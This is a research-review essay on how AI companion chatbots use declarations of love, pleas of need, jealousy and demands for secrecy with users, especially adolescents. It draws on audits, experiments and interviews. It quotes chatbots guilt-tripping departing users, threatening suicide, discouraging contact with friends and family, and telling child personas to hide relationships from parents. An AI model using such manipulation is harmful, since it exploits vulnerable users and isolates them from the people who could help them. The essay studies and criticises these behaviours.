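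At the end, the team told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye for no extra pay, which about 44% took. The warm and cold groups did not clearly differ overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot in just one session, and their odds of saying goodbye were half as high. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

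The strongest evidence concerns wellbeing. The warm versions raised people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month, and emotional health did not differ at the end. The margin of error was 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a meaningful average benefit or harm is unlikely, though a few people could still have done badly. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

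The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, which makes it harder to attribute these results to affection. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a range slightly wider than the trial's. Participants may have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them. They were also all adults in a monitored study who used the chatbot for a few minutes a day, and their circumstances were very different from those of a 15-year-old alone with Kai at midnight.

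### Knowing that it is a machine

Everyone in that trial knew they were talking to an AI, but the warm versions still affected them. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that users acknowledge the AI is artificial yet experience the relationship as genuine. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, quotes a Replika user who knew they were falling in love with a chatbot. They had cried about it, searched Google for answers and wanted to know whether it was wrong.

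UX Magazine's *your users know its a machine* describes an experiment in which Castiello, Jain Pitliya, Lametti and Murphy told participants beforehand that they would be chatting with a computer program that had no mental life and no real personality. When asked to judge whether they would get along with the program *if it were a real person*, participants still preferred versions that imitated their own personality. People can answer that question much as they would say which character in a novel they would like to meet. The result therefore shows that the disclosure did not stop participants imagining a person, but it is weaker evidence of whether they felt liked.

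Nass and Moon's explanation fits the puzzle most easily, since people can respond socially out of habit without believing that a machine is conscious. Kirk and colleagues' results partly fit it too. Participants' view of the chatbot as a friend or a tool formed within the first week and then stayed stable. A single session did not change their beliefs about whether AI is actually conscious. After a month, those who had used the warm versions rated AI consciousness as 4.9 points more likely, although most people still thought AI was not conscious. The social response may come first and the belief later, but the researchers measured those beliefs only at the end of the month, so they cannot establish the order.

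The rise was larger, at 11 points, when the question was how conscious AI *seems*. The difference between those two questions explains much of the puzzle. Maya can say that Kai has no feelings and still feel, while reading its message, that someone cares about her. But Chu and colleagues cite research in which people found a reply less sincere and felt less understood when they knew it came from an AI.

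### The case for warmth

Many users say this kind of language helps them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research in which Replika users reported emotional support, companionship and a sense of being understood. Shekhar and Mabaso cite a study in which talking to an AI companion reduced momentary loneliness as much as talking to a person did. They also analysed YouTube comments on a news report about companions and found that some commenters described AI companionship as a response to harmful or disappointing human relationships. De Freitas argues that reliable support can be beneficial and that attachment is not harmful in itself.

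Kirk and colleagues' trial supports part of this. Participants felt more understood by the warm versions, one of the largest differences in the trial. For a teenager who has nobody to talk to that evening, feeling understood for ten minutes has some value even if it does nothing for their wellbeing a month later. The findings of a short study of loneliness and a month-long study of health can therefore both be correct.

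But this is mostly an argument for responsiveness. Kai could have recognized why the group chat hurt and told Maya that her reaction made sense without claiming to love her. Anyone who defends the declaration itself has to show that it adds a benefit beyond that of attentive, empathetic replies, and the trial did not test that. The trial does suggest that users can do without much simulated affection, since participants found the cold versions as helpful as the warm ones and more engaging as the weeks went by.

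## Expressions of need

When Kai told Maya that it loved her, she didn't have to do anything about it. A week later she writes that it's eleven o'clock and she has a test in the morning. Kai answers, "Okay. It gets so quiet when you go. I always think you won't come back." Now she has to choose between going to sleep and comforting Kai.

Kai's answer is an expression of need because it suggests that Maya's leaving will hurt it. A chatbot can also express need mid-conversation, for instance by repeatedly asking whether the user still loves it. "You're leaving already?" puts pressure on the user but doesn't claim that anyone will suffer. Kai's story about eating lunch alone made it seem vulnerable, but didn't describe any suffering that Maya could prevent. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest that a chatbot could tell a departing user "I'll be here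 when you get back", which is warm and makes leaving easy.

### Why a plea might work

A chatbot's plea may keep Maya in the conversation by making her feel guilty. People who think they have hurt someone often try to make up for it, and Maya can do so immediately by staying. However, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) doubted that a plea would produce much guilt in a first conversation, because guilt typically arises in relationships that are already close.

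Another possible reason people stay is the urge to give care. Attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their carers, describes one system that makes people seek comfort when they are upset and another that makes them offer it when someone else is. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a chatbot can engage both. If Kai comforts Maya on bad days and pleads with her not to leave at night, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need her. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture" and predicts that the more attached people are, the longer pleas will keep them talking.

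Even a simple machine can prompt people to care for it. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces the idea back to the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s that died if neglected, which distressed children. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small robot fearfully objected to being switched off. Participants left it on more often when it objected, and they frequently gave compassion as their reason. They had no long relationship with the robot, although switching off a robot may feel more final than closing an app.

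Politeness could produce some of the same behaviour even in users who feel no concern for the chatbot. People usually say goodbye before ending a conversation, and walking off while the other person is still talking feels rude. Someone might answer Kai's plea for the same reason they say "thanks, bye" to a stranger on the phone.

These explanations predict different behavior. A user who is only being polite sends one more message and leaves, while one who feels guilty apologizes or stays. One who wants to care for the chatbot stays until it seems better and may come back early to check on it. If that continues for months, a teenager who came for comfort can end up looking after the chatbot.

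### How apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

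The study found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4%, though an earlier draft gave 43%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The tactics' shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one.

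| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that the user hurts it by leaving | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Writes as though the user can't leave without its permission | 13% |
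| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as though the user hadn't said it | 3% |

Only emotional neglect clearly matches the definition of an expression of need. It appeared in about 8% of all farewell replies from the five apps. If their users say goodbye about as often as the people in the three sets of conversations, these replies would occur in 1–2% of conversations, or three to seven times a year for someone who has one conversation a day. This estimate is a rough average, and a teenager with a clingy persona on PolyBuzz could see far more. It also leaves out expressions of need at other points in a conversation, which the audit didn't look for.

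The differences between apps are hard to interpret. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it is the company that described choosing replies by whether they would keep users talking. This is some evidence against the idea that selecting for engagement always produces clingy goodbyes, though Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the results partly reflect how those characters were described. Knox and colleagues mention a Character.AI character named "possessive boyfriend". Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but it differs from the others in too many ways to tell which design choice made the difference.

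### What the pleas achieved

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking in an experiment with 1,161 American adults, whose average age was 42. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the team had built on GPT-4 to sound like a companion app. Participants then had to say goodbye, and the researchers randomly varied Jessie's answer. In the neutral version, Jessie wished them a calm and peaceful day. In the need version, it wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

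A button for ending the conversation then appeared, but participants could continue for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them a small amount for the extra time but didn't mention the payment beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

| Jessie's answer to the farewell | Further messages from the user | Further seconds in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
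| Need ("I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 1.46 | 55 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Curiosity ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 |

The plea quadrupled messages, but from a very low base, and it had the smallest effect of the five tactics on both measures. Premature exit had almost as little effect. The curiosity hook, the audit's fear-of-missing-out tactic, had a much larger one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that users stayed on the apps longer and that engagement after a goodbye rose as much as 14-fold, which is the figure for the curiosity hook. Both findings come from the experiment with Jessie, not from users of the apps.

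Even the fourfold increase may overstate the effect of the plea. The neutral message completes the farewell, whereas each of the other messages gives the user something to answer. A better comparison would include a friendly reply that also invites an answer, such as a question about the user's plans for tomorrow. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of need from the effect of an unfinished exchange.

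The messages people sent support this caution. The researchers read 50 conversations for each tactic, all from participants who sent at least one more message after it. After the plea, 54% of these participants answered politely, 21% pushed back and only 2% seemed curious. Across the five tactics, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. One participant told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another, who had met Jessie about 15 minutes earlier and was trying to leave, answered the chatbot's repeated pleas by reassuring it, "You have been more than enough".

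Participants also rated how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt after Jessie's answer. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis to test whether a message changed a feeling and whether that feeling predicted how long people stayed. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words but none of the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short retorts. The plea seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would write next, and this worked against staying.

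This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that guilt wasn't important in these conversations. The researchers varied the message, not how guilty participants felt, and some people may not like to admit feeling guilty towards a computer program. Politeness fits the replies best, but the researchers didn't ask whether participants wanted to look after Jessie, so caregiving remains a possible explanation.

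Participants also varied widely in how many messages they sent after the plea. The standard deviation was 2.2 messages, more than twice the mean of 0.93. The spread would have been much smaller if nearly everyone had sent a single courteous reply, so some participants must have stayed a good deal longer. The paper doesn't identify who they were, which would be more useful than the average for a question about vulnerable users.

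### Why pleading is a poor strategy with most adults

In a further experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using a companion app and read one of the same farewell exchanges, except that the neutral reply was plainer. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 70 after the plea and 46 after the neutral reply. Their intention to criticize the app to others was also higher after the plea (62 versus 35), and they were more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. Only the reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm provoked a worse reaction. The curiosity hook did not measurably worsen any of these responses.

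Some people who had talked to the pleading version of Jessie, or another manipulative version, later discussed it on Reddit without being asked. They called the chatbot "clingy" and "whiny", and several compared it to former friends or partners who had treated them badly.

In brief chats with adults, expressions of need were among the weakest tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested, and they annoyed people. A company that wanted users to return next month would do better without them, at least on average. It would also lose little by removing them, since the curiosity hook keeps people chatting longer and draws fewer complaints. A law that banned only simulated distress would still allow that hook.

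Some of the apps' pleas probably come from training on fiction and from the chatbots' personas. Others may persist because they work on a minority of users, like the 2% of simulated users whom a chatbot learned to manipulate. An average across 1,161 adults wouldn't rule that out, and the main concern is the participants who stayed longest.

### Users who look after their chatbot

The evidence for role reversal comes from people who had used a chatbot for much longer than 15 minutes. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from Replika's Reddit forum, written between 2017 and 2021. Many users described a chatbot that missed them when they were away, was lonely and wanted their attention. One felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. Another told Replika they were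 going to delete it, and it "began to cry". They deleted it, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

Some Replikas said they were depressed, and a few said they wanted to die. One user did everything they could to help their Replika and assure her that she was loved. Others believed they had caused the problem, because the chatbot tended to mirror what they wrote. A user felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika but could not bring themselves to delete it, because it was also their best friend. People in this position may start to hide their own low moods from the chatbot, which would defeat its purpose as a confidant.

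Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, meaning that users adopted the chatbot's supposed point of view and weighed its needs against their own. They argue that this makes dependence on a companion different from dependence on social media, whose users don't worry about hurting the app. Help would also have to be different, because advice about screen time won't do much for someone who believes that logging off is cruel.

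These accounts don't show how common the experience was. The researchers searched for posts with words related to mental health, so they could be expected to find distress, and they didn't know the users' ages. At the time, Replika combined a much older language model with scripted dialogue. The forum's users also complained about the neediness, calling their chatbots "toxic" and comparing them to abusive partners, but unlike most of Jessie's users, some kept using the chatbots.

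Newer studies describe the same pattern. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a woman who had earlier credited a chatbot with helping to keep her alive told it that she felt "really guilty" for not spending more time with it. Gratitude may have strengthened her sense of obligation, and she could have felt guilty even if the chatbot had never complained.

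Users can feel guilty even when a chatbot doesn't plead with them. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the chatbot was a program, but realized that its existence seemed to depend on him and worried about what would happen to it if he could no longer log in. Removing every expression of need from the chatbot's messages might not have relieved him, because part of the problem was that the relationship had no natural end. Some Tamagotchis solved this more kindly by having a well-kept pet grow up, find a partner and move out.

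The closest evidence on adolescents is *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, which analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. Some writers felt guilt or obligation towards their companion even though they knew it was artificial. But a language model inferred the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of school, and the analysis was designed to find attachment and distress. The study shows that some young people probably feel responsible for a chatbot, but not how many do or whether the chatbot's pleas caused the feeling.

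Feeling needed isn't always bad. Laestadius and colleagues found that it made some users feel valued, and one described how they and their Replika helped each other "get through the day". Caring for a pet can help a lonely teenager for similar reasons. But a dog really does need feeding, and its needs have limits, whereas a chatbot can ask for reassurance at any hour and doesn't benefit from receiving it.

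### Longer relationships and younger users

A plea could be more effective with Maya, a 15-year-old who has talked to Kai every night for six months, than with the adults who talked to Jessie in the experiment. She has a relationship in which guilt could develop, and more to lose if it goes wrong. Kai can also refer to things she has told it. The adults had finished a paid task and had no reason to expect to meet Jessie again, but Maya will be back tomorrow and may want to avoid sulky messages. De Freitas also suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control.

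There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Maya may tire of a plea she has heard forty times, much as the warm chatbots in the month-long British trial became less engaging. Teenagers can be quick to mock a chatbot that sounds melodramatic. If Kai's neediness puts her off, she can edit the persona or choose another character, which is much easier than changing a friend.

No experiment has settled this. In a separate experiment with 1,160 adults, De Freitas and colleagues compared 5-minute with 15-minute conversations and found that length made no difference. But they tested only the curiosity hook, which doesn't depend on closeness, and 15 minutes is too short to represent a long relationship. They list adolescents and long-term use as subjects for future research.

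An experiment that made chatbots plead with lonely 14-year-olds would be hard to justify. Researchers could begin with adults, building up their attachment to a chatbot over several weeks and then varying only its farewell, which would test De Freitas's prediction directly. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* provides questionnaire items on guilt at neglecting an AI and on wanting to comfort it, so the study could measure these separately. For adolescents, a company whose chatbots already plead could remove the pleas for a randomly chosen half of its young users, then compare how easily the two groups log off and how late they stay up.

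## Expressions of exclusivity

On Thursday Maya tells Kai that Priya, a girl in her art class, has invited her to stay over on Saturday. Kai could answer in any of these ways:

- "Have fun. You're the only one who really understands me, you know."
- "Be careful. I'm the only one who really gets you."
- "So you'd rather be with her than with me?"
- "Go if you like, but don't tell her or your mum about us. They'd spoil it."

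All four replies are expressions of exclusivity, but they put different kinds of pressure on Maya.

When a chatbot tells a teenage girl "You're the only one who understands me", it gives her a special status. Her friends have just left her out of a group chat, so being somebody's favourite means a lot to her, and she can still go to Priya's. A shared history makes the claim more believable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that private context built up with an AI can make it seem like someone with whom the user has a unique and irreplaceable connection. But the same model can send the same message to thousands of other users that evening. Knox and colleagues warn that users may feel betrayed by this, because people expect some exclusivity from a friend or partner.

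When a chatbot says "I'm the only one who gets you," it devalues the other people in the user's life. Many adolescents already believe that nobody understands them, so they may not question the claim. A chatbot can also give this impression without stating it. Suppose Maya writes to her chatbot, Kai, about her mother mostly on days when they have quarrelled, and Kai is sycophantic and agrees with her each time. After a few months, Kai has taken Maya's side in dozens of arguments without hearing her mother's account of any of them.

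Jealousy and demands for loyalty from a chatbot make it harder for a user to see other people or to leave the chatbot. Kai's question about Priya makes a sleepover feel like a betrayal. A Character.AI chatbot asked Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who later died by suicide, to stay loyal to it, and a plea like that would have the same effect on Maya. She can avoid Kai's jealousy by cancelling the sleepover or by never mentioning Priya again. The second option lets her keep her friend, but it means she has started to manage Kai's moods.

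Secrecy keeps other people from correcting a child's view of the relationship. Maya's mother might point out that a good boyfriend wouldn't sulk whenever Maya makes a friend, but only if she knows about Kai. Secrecy is probably the most serious of the four for a child, however gently the chatbot asks for it, because it keeps people from challenging the other three.

### Sixteen romantic relationships

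The most detailed account of this language in real relationships is *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, which Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington published in September 2026. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries, for about an hour each, about a current or past romantic relationship with a chatbot. All were 18 to 25 at the time of the relationship. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts, chosen in response to prompts about key moments such as a bedtime conversation. Some participants used companion apps such as Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI, while at least five had a relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

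Chen and Hiniker sorted the chatbots' behaviour into three themes: manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating the user's boundaries.

Chatbots created a sense of intimacy partly by escalating the relationship. One ended an essay with thanks to "my human partner", and when the participant asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing. Another told a participant that she was the most important person in its life and more or less proposed. Chatbots also often agreed with people. One told a woman who said she gave up easily that backing away was "a very smart thing to do", and she began to seek its judgement more often. The companion of a man whose family didn't understand his autism claimed to have had the same trouble with its own family. Several chatbots insisted that they were real, or that their love was.

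The theme of co-dependency includes the companion that kept asking for reassurance that its user loved it, and chatbots that ended almost every message with another question. It also covers disparagement of other people. Chen and Hiniker report that some companions told users that their family or friends didn't understand them or didn't deserve their trust, and presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood.

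The main example is milder than that summary. When a participant's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her chatbot said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. It promised to stay by her side even if other people did not understand her, and to create memories that belonged "only to us". A sympathetic aunt might have said the same about the parents, but she would be less likely to present herself as the one person who would always understand.

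Jealousy is categorised as a boundary violation. When one woman told her Character.AI companion that she had a boyfriend, it asked why she had another man. It reacted slightly better when she started calling him her "boy best friend". Later, when she travelled to her boyfriend's city, she got notifications on her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else, including one that read "I could be better."

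Another woman's companion, also on Character.AI, told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention. When she wanted to break up, it begged her not to leave and threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her and put her off trying another AI relationship. Some companions kept making conversations sexual after participants had told them to stop, and others picked fights. One accused its user of being unfaithful because a male student was sitting next to her in their imaginary lecture hall.

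Chen and Hiniker call these behaviours relationship-based deceptive patterns. A deceptive pattern, also called a dark pattern, is a design that leads users to act in the product's interest against their own. Relationship-based patterns do this by exploiting "the human impulse to build and tend relationships". Examples from before chatbots include pop-ups worded to express disappointment at a user's choice and on-screen characters that nudge users to act.

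The examples leave little doubt that the chatbots played on people's wish to look after a relationship, but it is less clear that this always benefited the product. It seems to have done so in one case, where a chatbot boyfriend would angrily block a participant during arguments. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. The suicide threat seems to have had the opposite effect, since it put a customer off AI relationships altogether. Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but their evidence is what the chatbots wrote and what users remembered, which doesn't show how the companies trained or instructed the chatbots.

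With only sixteen participants, the study also can't show how common these experiences are. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships and may have had more intense experiences than casual users. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and the prompts asked for memorable moments, so dull or healthy conversations were less likely to appear. The woman with the jealous companion shared no excerpts, so her account comes only from her interview. Stigma may have kept other people from taking part or made participants hold things back. Chen and Hiniker suggest that disparaging remarks may stop some people from seeking support elsewhere, but the study measured no outcomes, such as whether participants saw less of their friends.

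### What chatbots wrote to child accounts

None of those participants was a minor. The nearest evidence on younger users comes mostly from adults posing as children. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the campaign group's staff and contract researchers opened Character.AI accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They spent about 50 hours talking to 50 chatbots and told each one the child's age. They logged 669 harmful replies and classed 173 of them, roughly one every 17 minutes, as emotional manipulation and addiction.

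Several chatbots told testers posing as children to hide a romantic relationship from their parents, and some claimed that the relationship was special in a way no one else would understand. One tester, playing 14-year-old River, told an 18-year-old boyfriend character that they worried their parents would disapprove of him. The character suggested keeping the relationship secret and said the parents "won't suspect a thing".

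A chatbot based on Eeyore, the gloomy donkey in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, convinced a 13-year-old persona that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. Gloom is in character for Eeyore, so this could have happened without anyone planning it. But a lonely girl who believed the chatbot would have lost the two friends who came.

In other conversations, the tester brought up exclusivity first. "Amir", a 14-year-old who had just moved to a new state, told a superhero character that he didn't need the kids at school because he had her. She replied that they made an unstoppable team and that he didn't need validation from anyone else. This exchange is worrying because it shows that the chatbot would go along with a boy's withdrawal from his classmates, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would prompt him to withdraw.

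The counts also need careful interpretation because ParentsTogether Action campaigns on child safety, its testers sometimes raised sensitive topics on purpose, and they held longer conversations only with the 26 chatbots that had most readily developed a conversation. The report has no separate counts for invitations to secrecy or disparaging remarks. Character.AI later banned open-ended chat for under-18s.

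Tests on other apps found milder expressions of exclusivity. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that when testers mentioned friends who were worried about their use, companions discouraged them from listening to those friends. According to Egypt Independent, a Replika told one tester not to "let what others think dictate how much we talk, okay?" The chatbot was advising the tester to discount friends' outside view of the chatbot itself, which makes this different from ordinary advice about thinking for yourself.

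GovTech reports that Hiniker has also reviewed transcripts in which chatbots told children "you don't have to tell your parents, you can just talk to me". The chatbots permit secrecy here rather than request it, but permission may be enough for a bullied child who dreads the conversation at home to keep the bullying secret.

### Isolation by partners and groomers

Research on abusive relationships explains why isolation matters. In *A grounded theory of female adolescents' dating experiences and factors influencing safety*, teenagers described partners who cut a girl off from her social circle. This kept her from leaving, her circle from stepping in and her parents from learning of the abuse. Abused men in *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* also lost people who might have helped them, and isolation reinforced the idea that they could trust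 only their partner.

Groomers also use exclusivity. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* describes a sequence in which the adult becomes a central figure in the child's life, checks what the parents know and then builds a relationship of secrecy and exclusivity. Groomers often alienate children from people they trust so that the children won't report what happens. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* summarizes another model of grooming with an "exclusivity stage", in which conversations become more intimate and the child grows dependent.

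The comparison with chatbots holds for the effect on the recipient. A teenager who hears every day that others don't understand her, and tells nobody about it, loses the same outside opinions whether she hears it from a boyfriend or a language model. The Northern Irish men found that "keeping the peace" came to matter more than making their own choices, and the woman who renamed her boyfriend for her chatbot's benefit was also keeping the peace. A partner can also apply pressure without being in the room. Teenagers in the dating research said that suicide threats often came by phone or after a break-up, when a physical threat was impossible.

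The comparison with coercive control and grooming fails on intention. *Coercive Control and Mother–Child Relationships* traces the term "coercive control" to a 2007 book by Evan Stark, who used it for a pattern of behaviour intended to gain complete control over the victim's life. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents* describes grooming as a deliberate strategy for gaining sexual access to a child. A chatbot may have no aim of its own. Knox and colleagues point out that its possessive language can come from training data full of jealous lovers, from training for engagement or from characters that users choose. They quote a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had nothing to gain from ending a marriage, told the reporter Kevin Roose that he and his spouse didn't love each other and that he was in love with the chatbot.

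Teenagers could find the problem harder to recognize because the chatbot doesn't intend harm. Most of the teenagers in the dating research thought of abuse as something a person does in order to hurt. By that standard, a chatbot that acts jealous isn't abusive, so a girl who has learned to watch for cruelty in a boyfriend might not be wary of a chatbot like Kai.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" when the user is a minor. A company could argue that it didn't design its chatbot to express jealousy. That defence would be weaker against a separate item, which covers encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults and doesn't mention design. The bill became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January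 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

A chatbot also has little power to enforce what it asks. One of the Northern Irish men had a partner who took his keys and told him he couldn't leave. Kai can't lock a door or turn up at Priya's house, and Maya can delete it. *Development and Validation of a Scale to Measure Controlling Behaviors* notes that control in teenage relationships often occurs without other violence, but victims may still fear for their safety, even after leaving. Maya may feel guilty about leaving Kai, but she has no reason to fear that it will come after her.

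No one knows how often such language isolates people. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that 2.1% of posts described damage to relationships with family and friends. Some of those posts described families intervening or partners feeling uncomfortable, so the chatbot's words were not always the direct cause. People who post there may also be reluctant to describe the downsides of AI companionship.

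Users also often keep their relationships with chatbots secret without being encouraged to. A 32-year-old man in *Digital Companionship* (2025) said he wouldn't feel comfortable telling his family and friends about his relationship with Replika. About a third of the users in that study reported negative consequences, including shame. A parent who discovers that a child has been hiding a chatbot therefore can't assume that the chatbot suggested it. But a teenager who is already embarrassed will find it easy to agree if a chatbot does suggest secrecy.

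### Two hard cases

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who hadn't yet started college, asked her Replika whether she would end up alone with her cats. It told her she would meet lots of cool people, "and you have me". When she later said she would like to go out and talk to people instead, it agreed that she should, and added that until then she always had it.

Chen and Hiniker list this under co-dependency. It isn't an expression of exclusivity in the sense used here, because the chatbot doesn't rank itself above anyone and encourages her to meet other people. Yet the participant said that "you have me" changed the chatbot from something like a tool into something more like a person. "Until then" could also make it easier to put off meeting people, since a substitute that is always available makes it less urgent. She still decided to delete the app after an exam, feeling that she no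 longer needed its support. The chatbot's emotional farewell made her hesitate.

A filter for the phrase "you have me" would have blocked this reply along with its encouragement. It makes more sense to look at how a chatbot responds when the user plans to see someone. This chatbot supported the plan, while the jealous companion on Character.AI did the opposite.

The other hard case is a jealous character that the user asked for. Someone who opens a chat with "possessive boyfriend" has chosen jealousy, and many readers enjoy it in novels. Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what they want on reflection, as when a smoker who hopes to quit asks for a cigarette. A user may want a jealous scene tonight without wanting a companion that makes her cancel plans. She may also not know what she has chosen. The companion that threatened suicide had seemed like a gentleman, but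 it was a user-made character based on a figure with a mental illness from a book the participant didn't know.

A companion's jealousy can do more harm when the rival is real. The professor character who was jealous of an imaginary student was tiresome, but giving in to him would have had no consequences for his user outside the story. Giving in to the companion that resented a real boyfriend could have ended the user's relationship. Maya can enjoy the drama if Kai sulks about a rival guitarist in a story they are writing together. Her request for a jealous character is a poor excuse for him to sulk about Priya, especially since Maya is 15 and may have no relationship of her own to compare it with. Knox and colleagues suggest that such exchanges teach young users unhealthy ways of relating, though nobody has tested this.

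A developer could let a character express jealousy within a story but have it stop when the user mentions a real friend. Many users play themselves, so it may be unclear whether a friend they mention is real or fictional. The chatbot could ask. If it is still unclear, treating the friend as real is safer, since the worst result of being wrong is a slightly less dramatic story.

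## Why adolescents respond, and which respond most

An adult might find Kai's messages funny. Developmental psychologists have several explanations for why Maya, who is 15, would find them harder to dismiss. Most of these explanations come from studies of friends, parents and first partners done long before companion chatbots existed, so they may not apply to chatbots.

### Approval, rejection and self-control

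Being left out seems to hurt adolescents more than adults. In 2010, Catherine Sebastian and colleagues had girls and women play an online game of catch in which the other players, who were computer-controlled, stopped throwing them the ball. Girls aged 11 to 15 reported lower moods afterwards than the women did. Adolescents also respond strongly to approval. Lauren Sherman and colleagues (2016) scanned teenagers' brains while showing them photographs on an imitation of Instagram, with invented numbers of likes. A brain region involved in reward responded more strongly when a teenager's own photograph had many likes.

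An expression of love gives Maya approval soon after a rejection, so on this evidence it should affect her more than it would an adult. But the participants in both experiments thought other people were judging them, whereas Maya knows Kai is a machine.

The best-known theory of adolescent impulsiveness, which Laurence Steinberg and B. J. Casey developed separately in 2008, is that the brain's reward systems become more responsive around puberty, while the systems for self-control mature slowly into the twenties. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, suggest that this gap makes adolescents more susceptible to rewarding conversations with AI. In Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan gives a similar reason why lines such as "I think we're soulmates"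 are powerful. The theory seems to fit expressions of need best. Maya knows at eleven o'clock that she should sleep, but comforting Kai brings relief at once, and she won't feel the tiredness until morning.

Steinberg and colleagues later tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. On average, the appetite for excitement peaked at about 19, while self-control kept improving into the mid-twenties. Critics accept that both change with age but doubt that the gap between them explains much of adolescents' behavior. Kathryn Mills and colleagues (2014) examined repeated brain scans of 33 people and found the predicted lag in many, but its size was not clearly related to how many risks they took. Eveline Crone and Ronald Dahl (2012) argued that adolescents can control themselves well when a goal matters to them. Daniel Romer and colleagues (2017) attributed much apparent impulsiveness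 to exploration and inexperience.

When a chatbot pleads with an adolescent not to leave, she might stay because she can't resist or because nobody has ever pleaded with her before. If she can't resist, she will stay even when she recognizes the plea as a trick. If the plea works because it is new to her, she can learn to handle it, and a 15-year-old who has already had a clingy boyfriend might cope better than a 20-year-old who hasn't.

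### Identity and the feeling of being misunderstood

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson thought that adolescents' main task was to work out who they are, and that other people's reactions helped them do it. Fu and Zhao (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a theoretical paper with no data of its own. They argue that adolescents have an intense need to be seen and understood, and that a chatbot meets it with feedback free of judgement and parental expectations.

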